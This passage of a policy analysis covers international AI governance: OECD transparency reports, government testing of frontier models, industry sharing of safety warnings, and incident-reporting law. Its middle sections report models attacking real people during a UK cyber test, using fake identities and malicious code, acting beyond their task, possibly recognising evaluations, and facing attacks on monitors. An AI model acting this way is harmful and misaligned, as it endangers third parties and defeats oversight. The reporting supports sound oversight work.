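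Anthropic's *Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence, which directs the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub. It treats most of the other questions the same way. Anthropic can revise its web pages at any time, so someone who follows the link a year later may not find the answer the company gave in April 2025. The short answer is not evidence that Anthropic tests less than the other companies.

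Nobody could rank the four companies' testing from these answers. When asked in Question 1d whether they use incident reports to identify risks, Anthropic, KDDI and OpenAI answered yes and the school answered no. Those answers are easy to compare but contain almost no information about what any of the companies does with an incident report.

### What the first reviews found

Perset and Fialho Esposito grouped the practices in the 20 submissions by the framework's seven themes. The OECD (2025) gave a favourable summary of the results, saying that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and the use of AI tools to examine models. However, these self-descriptions are weak evidence of a trend because there were no earlier reports to compare them with.

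The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, a preliminary look at the first 19 reports, found that companies' practices varied with their size and customers. Larger companies often concentrated on systemic risks such as large-scale misuse, and smaller ones on the risks of their own sector. Consumer-facing firms tended to publish documentation about their models, while firms that sell to other businesses often gave it only to clients. Disclosure about training data was inconsistent, and only a few large technology companies had adopted technical marks for AI-generated content.

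In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that reporting organizations often named EU legislation as an influence on their governance. KDDI, for example, lists the EU's AI Act among the rules it considers when it classifies risks. The reports varied widely, which Hersey attributed partly to the unstructured form.

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed some of the framework's designers, members of civil society groups, and staff at large companies that build or use AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon fund Brookings, and one author has since moved to Amazon Web Services. The study is nevertheless fairly critical of large developers.

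One of the Brookings study's more positive findings was that preparing a report helped organisations clarify who was responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an OECD blog post with the same main title as the Brookings study, describes similar findings from University of Tokyo researchers' interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Many interviewees valued the internal work as highly as the published report.

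This is plausible, since a company has to find out what its incident procedure is before it can describe it. But the evidence comes mostly from companies that chose to take part and had reason to justify the effort. It also concerns coordination, and neither study measured whether any system became safer as a result.

The 24 participating organisations varied in size: 18 had at least 250 employees, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than ten. But fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had filed a report. About half of the survey's respondents knew of the framework only in general terms. Awareness in the wider industry is probably lower, because Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, specialist mailing lists and Slack channels, where people interested in AI governance are easy to find.

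The same openness made the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight wrote as developers, six as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), and the rest took other approaches. Most reports did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. Few gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether a safeguard worked.

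Bogen and colleagues also found that companies with the most public attention and resources may give less detail than smaller ones, because they can refer readers to documents they already published. Anthropic's one-sentence answers fit this pattern, though OpenAI's account of GPT-4o does not.

### Version 2.0 and its first results

The OECD rewrote the questionnaire in response to complaints like these. After a pilot with organisations from seven countries, it launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. It demonstrated the new version on 2 June (OECD, 2026). Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and see how each describes it. The new version directs model developers, application developers and deployers to the questions most relevant to their roles. It also has questions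 about AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks with limited human supervision.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now explicitly invites developers, deployers and providers of advanced AI systems to report, though deployers had already done so under the first version. The larger change is that the OECD reduced the effort required, mainly to attract small and medium-sized firms. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate light version for these firms, so that expectations of large developers would not fall. The OECD instead chose a single, simpler questionnaire with different routes through it.

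More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by the launch. The OECD encouraged them to report by 1 September 2026, the cut-off for inclusion in its next analytical review, though companies could still submit at any time. It later moved the cut-off to 15 January 2027, according to its 23 November blog post *Inside AI risk management*. By 30 November, about 20 of the organisations had a new report on the website. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those without one.

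The first results come from 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of these 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. That is low, given that an agent's access largely determines how much damage it can do. A model that can only draft an email is much less dangerous than the same model with permission to send it.

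OECD analysts would have found it harder to produce such counts from the free-text answers in the first version. The new counts still need to be read with care, because a frontier developer and a firm with a handful of employees each count as one organisation, and a ticked box does not prove that the company's answer is accurate.

### Why nobody checks the answers

Under the OECD's disclaimer, each organisation is solely responsible for the accuracy of its report. Listing a company under the HAIP Brand does not endorse its practices or certify that it complies with the code. Taking part also does not count as compliance with any other framework, so a report does not fulfil a company's duties under the EU's AI Act.

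The design follows from the G7's request for a way to monitor voluntary use of a voluntary code. The OECD's stated aims are to build trust, help organisations learn from one another and make practices more consistent across countries. Organisations can learn more from a frank account of an unfinished procedure than from a polished account, and companies would be less likely to write frankly for an inspector. In Tokyo in June 2025, researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, and several participants objected strongly that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and reward those that wrote to impress. Independent researchers score companies against their promises, but the OECD does not.

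There is probably a practical reason too. To check an answer about red-teaming, OECD staff would need access to models and internal records, which companies often refuse to give even to specialist evaluators.

These are good reasons not to rank companies, but weaker reasons to leave every factual statement unchecked. Under its rules, the OECD may remove a company from the HAIP Brand for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, but it assigns nobody to check for either. In practice, enforcement depends on journalists, researchers or employees noticing a discrepancy and raising it.

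Bogen and colleagues propose a less demanding remedy than inspection. Each company would state which parts of its report an independent auditor had reviewed, who the auditor was, when the review took place and what it found. Readers could then tell which statements had been checked, and the OECD would not have to judge any company's safety work.

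## Opening models to government evaluators in other countries

Staff at an AI institute can run a company's model themselves, whereas OECD staff cannot check what the company writes about its red-teaming. Companies give most of this access voluntarily, often to a foreign government.

### From agreement to published findings

The company and the institute first agree on what the institute may test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". In December 2025 it announced a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind. Such a memorandum records what both sides intend to do, but usually neither can enforce it in court.

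What testers can learn depends on the kind of access they get. They can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. In July 2026 AISI reported that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber capabilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

A closed model runs on the company's own computers, so an institute that used it like any other customer would run into the company's classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Testing with the filters on shows how well the company has protected the model, but much less about what the model could do for an attacker who got past them. To learn that, the institute needs a version without filters. AISI's *Incident Report*, its account of a test that went wrong in July 2026, explains that AISI can switch the filters off as a "trusted testing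 partner".

Some companies also let AISI examine safeguards that customers never see. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally. Internal documents help with this work because testers who know how a monitor operates can target its likely weak points.

Testing a model before release gives the company time to act on the findings. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, for example, covers a pre-release snapshot (a copy saved at one point in development) of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The company may still change the model afterwards, so the findings may not fully apply to the released version.

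The company can fix a problem only if the testers tell it what they found, but the public may learn about the test much later or never. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. The titles and summaries of its blog posts up to then name only five closed models it had tested. The public presumably saw most of the other results in combined form, if at all.

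AISI publishes findings unfavorable to companies. On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported that the model attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. However, outsiders can't tell whether a company has ever persuaded the institute to leave something out.

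### Agreements with the US and UK institutes

On 5 May 2026 the US institute, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft. MeriTalk reported that the CAISI agreements build on agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024.

| Company | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Voluntary collaboration, with tests since at least 2024 |
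| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Voluntary collaboration, with tests since at least 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Research memorandum, December 2025 |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Partnership, May 2026 |
| xAI | May 2026 | None announced on the institute's blog |

The general scope of the CAISI agreements is public. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* lists government evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards and targeted research. Developers "may" also supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, a wording that suggests CAISI cannot require them to. In the UK, AISI's partnership with Microsoft covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, as well as research on how society can withstand AI risks.

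The announcements leave out how many days the testers get, whether the company can delay or edit a publication, and which other parts of the government see the results. None of the publicly described terms gives an institute a veto over a release. The terms can also change, sometimes because the government wants them to. According to MeriTalk, CAISI renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, so the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI first accepted may no longer apply.

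### The Zero Energy test of two OpenAI models

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December 2026, shows what a foreign institute can add to a company's own assessment. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before the first Astra model came out, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level, so it stepped up its testing of the model's safeguards and its own security controls.

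The British test relates mainly to the second of these criteria. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had built a weak path into its earlier ranges for models to find, but left none in this one. It mainly measured whether a model could compromise the network with no human help, and also recorded how long it took and what it cost.

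GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

The test offers support but falls short of proof. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main limits: AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's definition concerns hardened targets, which in practice would usually have people watching for intruders. The results are strong evidence of what the model can do without its safeguards, but weak evidence of what the public could do with the version on sale.

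The timing limits how much influence the test can have had. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it about a week later with a Critical rating. OpenAI may have known the findings before the launch, but it had already suspected that the earlier Astra model was at this level. AISI published its report about two weeks after the launch, supporting a rating that OpenAI had already announced. Until then, customers and other governments had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own statements about the rating.

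A company also has little reason to rate its model too high, because a Critical rating brings expectations of stronger safeguards. A disagreement in which a company rated its model below the threshold and a foreign institute rated it above would be a harder test of the arrangement. The company could release the model anyway, and the institute could apply pressure mainly by publishing its findings.

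The test gave the British government its own evidence about the threat. When the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience, it could base that advice on a test run on a range whose design it had reviewed. Without access to the model, it would have had to rely on an American company's description.

### Two investigations of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, AISI's cyber testing harmed both its own reputation and that of a company's model. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs across seven models. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' classifiers. In ten runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities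 to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The institute then told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and warn affected users. AISI published its incident report on 4 August.

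In its report, AISI acknowledged several mistakes. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The test had no live monitoring. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI has since promised live monitoring and tighter network controls, and by early August it had searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

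Morton reported that Anthropic, in its first public reply, pointed to the test's missing safeguards and unrestricted internet use, and said it had found no evidence that the model escaped from its secure environment. This agrees with AISI's account, but it emphasises how AISI ran the test rather than how Anthropic trained the model. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and added that in some runs the agent went beyond its task even though it had the instructions to solve it as intended.

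OpenAI published its own account of its model's two actions. According to CTech, OpenAI described them as uses of the internet that the test instructions explicitly prohibited. AISI wrote that it had not specifically instructed the agent to stay off the open internet. Both statements could be true if the instructions banned only some uses of the internet. Readers can see the discrepancy only because both parties published their accounts.

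On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published a longer investigation into why the model had acted as it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) includes a close reading of the main transcript and a review of eight others, so the company evidently had the records of all nine runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped. For AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

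This finding matters when companies and institutes disagree about a bad result. A developer could argue that a model misbehaved only because it treated the situation as an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway. They also found similar results in models from other companies, which makes it harder to dismiss the case as a fault of one model or one test.

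XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised more often that they were being tested, which would mean that the tests had become less informative. A single joint report might have left out this disagreement.

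Still, both investigators had a stake in the findings, since AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model. In August AISI announced that METR, the non-profit evaluator, would carry out an independent review, although the two were still working out its scope. A review by an outside party is probably the best way to determine how much of what happened was due to the test and how much to the model. The Record noted that this and similar incidents had raised questions about liability, which Anthropic and AISI cannot settle by publishing their own accounts.

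### The international network

In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union founded a network of AI institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are public bodies, so companies take part only by supplying models and technical knowledge.

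Much of the network's work concerns testing methods. Two institutes can test the same model and get different results because they used different prompts, tools or time limits, and a joint exercise lets them find out which differences matter. The exercise that AISI reported in July 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Members exchanged views on good practice and open questions before the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and met again in Seoul that July.

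Membership does not appear to give an institute the right to test any company's model. Institutes get the most valuable access, to unreleased models and versions without filters, through agreements with individual companies. A Kenyan official may therefore help write good testing methods but be unable to use them on a frontier model before its release.

Some pairs of institutes have worked together more closely than the network as a whole. In April 2024 the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. Their institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. AISI also agreed with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 to share research findings and work on best practice.

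Companies can also influence how the institutes work. After the July incident, OpenAI offered to bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other AI companies to improve practices for high-risk tests. Companies know a great deal about such tests from running them often. But they would then be helping to set the conditions of their own evaluation, and a public body such as the network would be a better host.

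### Withheld models

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Citing the *Financial Times*, Jones (2026) wrote in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that only US vetting organisations had received the model and that Anthropic had never before bypassed AISI. The British government replied only that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

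When Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic offered it only to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. US government policy seems at least as likely a reason for this restriction as AISI's critical report of 4 August. Over the summer the government had banned exports of the previous generation of the model, after its Commerce Department warned that users could get around the guardrails. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that access had resumed with a new classifier. The October reports also show that Anthropic continued to cooperate with AISI on the July case.

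A foreign institute may therefore need the goodwill of both the company and its home government. This is a serious weakness for countries that hope to rely on testing by their own institutes. A ministry in London can be on excellent terms with a developer in San Francisco and still lose access to its models because of a US decision about exports.

Evaluators who are denied access sometimes get it later. Less than seven weeks after Kelly's article, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. But an institute that can't predict which models it will get has trouble planning its work and may hesitate to publish something that could offend a company that supplies them. AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that it has not become timid, though outsiders would not know if it had decided against writing some other report.

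### Short tests, security and duplication

The test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, which was enough because the model solved the range quickly. The older GPT-6 Astra had a median time of almost two days, so an institute with four days could fit in only about two such runs one after another. More computers would allow more runs at once, but no single run could last longer than the test period. AISI has found that limits on computing power change how capable an agent appears. Twelve failures in four days might therefore have meant only that the testers ran out of time.

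Building the tests also takes a long time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If a range takes five months to build and the first new model solves it at once, AISI has few ways left to distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Earlier access to unfinished models would help AISI plan harder tests.

Companies have reasonable security concerns. A frontier model without filters is more dangerous than the version on sale, and the July incident showed that a leading institute could lose control of what such a model did. In another experiment, which AISI published in April 2026, an agent in one of its test environments worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. But companies and their partners make similar mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in which a configuration error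 had connected Claude to the open internet during tests built by an outside evaluation partner. Better containment wherever tests take place is a more convincing answer to these concerns than keeping governments out.

The complaint about duplicated tests is weaker for now, because the announced agreements for frontier testing are mostly with two institutes, which have sometimes tested together. Preparing special versions for ten institutes, each with its own methods, would take a developer more time and make a leak more likely. A second test also has some value, since setup errors affected both the July case and Zero Energy, and another team might notice what the first had missed. If more countries ask for access, it would be sensible for a few well-secured institutes to test on behalf of the others, with published rules on how long they have, when they report and who else may see the results.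 Auditors hired by the companies could take over some of the routine checks, but they would answer to the companies that pay them.

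## Sharing warnings and reporting incidents

A developer works with its model every day, while outside evaluators usually have access for a few days, so the developer is often the first to discover a new way past the safeguards, a theft of the weights or an unexpected capability. It can tell other companies or a government, and that government can pass the information on to others.

| Channel | What they share | How fast | Confidentiality |
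|---|---|---|---|
| Company to company | Ways around safeguards, attackers' methods, dangerous capabilities | No published deadline | Private, under an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Company to government, by choice | New capabilities, early test results | As the two sides agree | As the two sides agree, sometimes classified |
| Company to government, by law | Incidents that meet a legal definition | Fixed deadlines run from 24 hours to 15 days | Regulators keep the reports out of public files |
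| Government to government | Whatever the first government chooses to pass on | No known deadline | Often classified |

In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Companies can share information informally and in both directions, before anything has gone wrong. Incident reports come afterwards, within a set period, and usually go one way, to an authority. A company that does only what reporting rules require may therefore never mention a near miss.

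### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that passes on information, identifies good safety practices and promotes research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six companies have their headquarters in the United States.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement on exchanging sensitive safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the categories it covers:

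- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt its behaviour. Examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. A member might describe a suspected group of attackers or the route they took.
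- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The published categories do not include a separate one for incidents. If a member's AI agent damaged a customer's systems, the member could share the flaw that caused the damage, but no category requires the member to report the damage itself.

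According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to work on dual-use prompts, requests that either a researcher or an attacker might make. The Forum gave no figures for how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them or how many flaws the recipients fixed. The update is good evidence that members use the channel, but it doesn't show how much safer their models have become.

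The Forum's founding mandate was to share information among companies and with governments and other interested parties. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a hearing in June that he had joined because industry would need credible channels to the public and policymakers. So far the private channel seems to serve mainly the member companies. In February the Forum wrote that it would build further channels to governments "as needed" and planned a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

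No Chinese company is a member of the Forum, although the best Chinese models are only months behind closed American ones in cyber capability. The agreement provides no channel for Forum members to tell a Chinese developer about a jailbreak that also works on its model, or for a Chinese lab to report a flaw in an American model. Chinese companies seem unlikely to join, partly because American developers regard Chinese espionage as one of the threats they need to warn each other about. An arrangement limited to urgent flaws would be easier to defend, since the recipient would learn about a weakness in its own model.

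### Competition law and other reasons for caution

Forum members are rivals, so they must design their exchanges to comply with competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar rule. Rivals may still talk to each other, but competition authorities worry mainly about information that helps companies coordinate, such as prices, costs and plans for future products.

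A jailbreak is fairly safe to share by that test, because a rival learns little from it about the sender's business. A warning about what an unreleased model can do is riskier, since rivals may learn from it how far ahead the sender is and get some idea of the launch date. An agreement that no member will release its next model until all members have a particular safeguard would be riskier still. It would restrict what customers can buy, even if the companies' only motive was safety.

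Legal doubt has not stopped cooperation altogether. In September, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that the three companies had been working together for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that collective safety mattered more than getting an antitrust exemption, and compared the work to how rivals in aviation cooperate on safety. We can't tell from his remark what the companies' lawyers told them to leave out of the discussions.

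Governments can issue guidance to reduce doubt about whether sharing information would violate antitrust law. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement on AI would be quick to write, but it would not prevent private parties from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

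An exemption written into law gives companies firmer protection. A bill by the US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Kitson reported that the measure had apparently been added to a defence bill, but that AI legislation was unlikely to pass before the end of the year. As described, the exemption would not clearly cover a warning that a model had escaped its developer's control. It also would not change European competition law, so companies that exchange information worldwide would still need to satisfy the European Commission.

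The third remedy is a neutral intermediary that receives a warning, removes the sender's name and commercial details, and passes on what the others need. The Forum already does some of this work. It says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. But because it depends on its members, it can't be as neutral between Google and a developer outside the group as it is between Google and Anthropic. A public agency would be more independent, though companies might tell it less if it could also fine them.

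Sharing some information carries risks unrelated to competition. A collection of working jailbreaks is useful to attackers, and each new recipient makes a leak more likely. The Forum therefore plans to give some of its tools only to selected recipients. Incident records can contain users' personal data, and a frank account of a failure may be used against the company in court. In its May brief, the Forum asked for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share. Protecting the act of sending a warning seems reasonable, as long as the company remains liable for the harm itself.

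### Incident reports under EU and Californian law

Some incidents are serious enough that the law requires a report. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both contain such a duty. The November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration, contains a promise on the same subject:

| | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | Paris Declaration |
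|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Governments, researchers and developers that signed |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Theft of or tampering with weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | Serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, all undefined |
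| First report | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Timely" |
| Recipient | The European AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Nobody named |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | None |

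The EU code of practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other kinds of serious harm. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that. A provider that has not signed the code must still report without undue delay, but has no fixed deadline.

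The rules differ most clearly when someone steals a model. A developer that has signed the EU code must report the theft of its model's weights within five days, even if nobody was hurt. California's SB 53 requires a report only once the theft has led to death or bodily injury, and by then the thieves could have been running the model for months. SB 53 is stricter about deception, however. If a model misleads its developer to get around monitoring, the developer may have to report it before anyone is harmed, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke the deception.

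Neither law would probably have required a report on what Claude Mythos 5 did in the July 2026 test, because nobody was injured and the model deceived an outsider rather than Anthropic. The Paris Declaration is worded loosely enough to cover the case as a control incident or as an early sign of something worse. Of the three texts, the declaration that companies accepted has the broadest definition of an incident but the weakest obligation. In Government.nl's version, the signatories also want rapid alert systems to build on existing cybersecurity arrangements. This is sensible because those arrangements already have staff on duty and procedures for urgent warnings.

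Confidentiality limits who benefits from a report. The AI Act requires the authorities to protect the information they receive, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services may share the reports with the federal government and certain state bodies, and from 2027 it must publish an annual summary without company names. SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the recipients, so they would have to learn about a Californian incident from the US federal government, the company or the press.

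### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a discovery that fell outside these definitions of an incident because nobody had yet used it to cause harm. While testing models not yet on sale, researchers at each company had independently found mathematical flaws in some of the encryption used on the internet. Because the flaws are mathematical, the main remedy is to move to different algorithms. The companies support a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

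*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that private talks with the US government had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that their models were advancing faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

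The public first heard on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks that same day to speed up their move to the new standards. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, named eight companies that backed the government's call: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

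Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said on 3 December that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse confirmed the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms. He said questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The UK AI Security Institute has working relationships with both companies, but the NCSC does not seem to have learned of the discovery through those relationships.

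The companies' statement mentions no government except that of the United States. Britain had a close intelligence partner that could tell it more than the public knew, but countries without one probably had to rely on the public announcement, even though their banks and ministries use much of the same encryption. Some private firms were better informed. Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had been briefed. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, so there was a practical reason to tell it early.

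The companies also had good reasons to tell Washington first. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. But the NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it could gain from a weakness that foreign governments had not yet fixed. No public evidence shows that it used the companies' findings in this way. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say when a government decides whether to keep a vulnerability secret. That would also help protect foreign users, though Americans would still make the decision.

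Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods, which is easy to justify because an attacker could use them. They are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot judge how prompt the companies were or how long the government waited before warning the public. According to VandeHei, the NSA's warning came sooner than the companies had expected.

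The lack of detail caused problems. Prince advised people to assume that the weaknesses affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods now in use on the web. Others tried to infer the affected algorithms from the NSA's guidance, while Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian worries that the panic will lead to hurried upgrades that take important systems offline. More precise information would have helped organisations decide what to replace first, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. Since the general remedy is the same whichever algorithm is affected, the agencies' caution was defensible at first, but it will become less so as the most important systems move to the new standards.

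Anthropic handled another discovery much more openly that week. Its model had found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main post-quantum standards. The company showed the results to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government, and published them on 30 November. The attack had no practical consequences for current systems, so openness carried little risk. But outside experts can also examine dangerous findings confidentially, and an international panel of them would give other governments an assessment that did not come solely from the companies and the NSA.

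VandeHei also reports, without naming sources, that the US government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in an arrangement that resembles secret regulation. If this is accurate, the government has more influence over releases than the published testing agreements suggest, and a company that shares a warning with its home government may prompt a request to stop.

### The US–China channel

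The United States and China have no intelligence partnership, so they would need a separate arrangement to warn each other. On 20 September 2026, after talks with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism". Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that it would cover AI incidents that could affect national security.

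Both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents after President Trump and President Xi Jinping met later that week. The governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House refers to "SI", for super intelligence, and the Chinese State Council to AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

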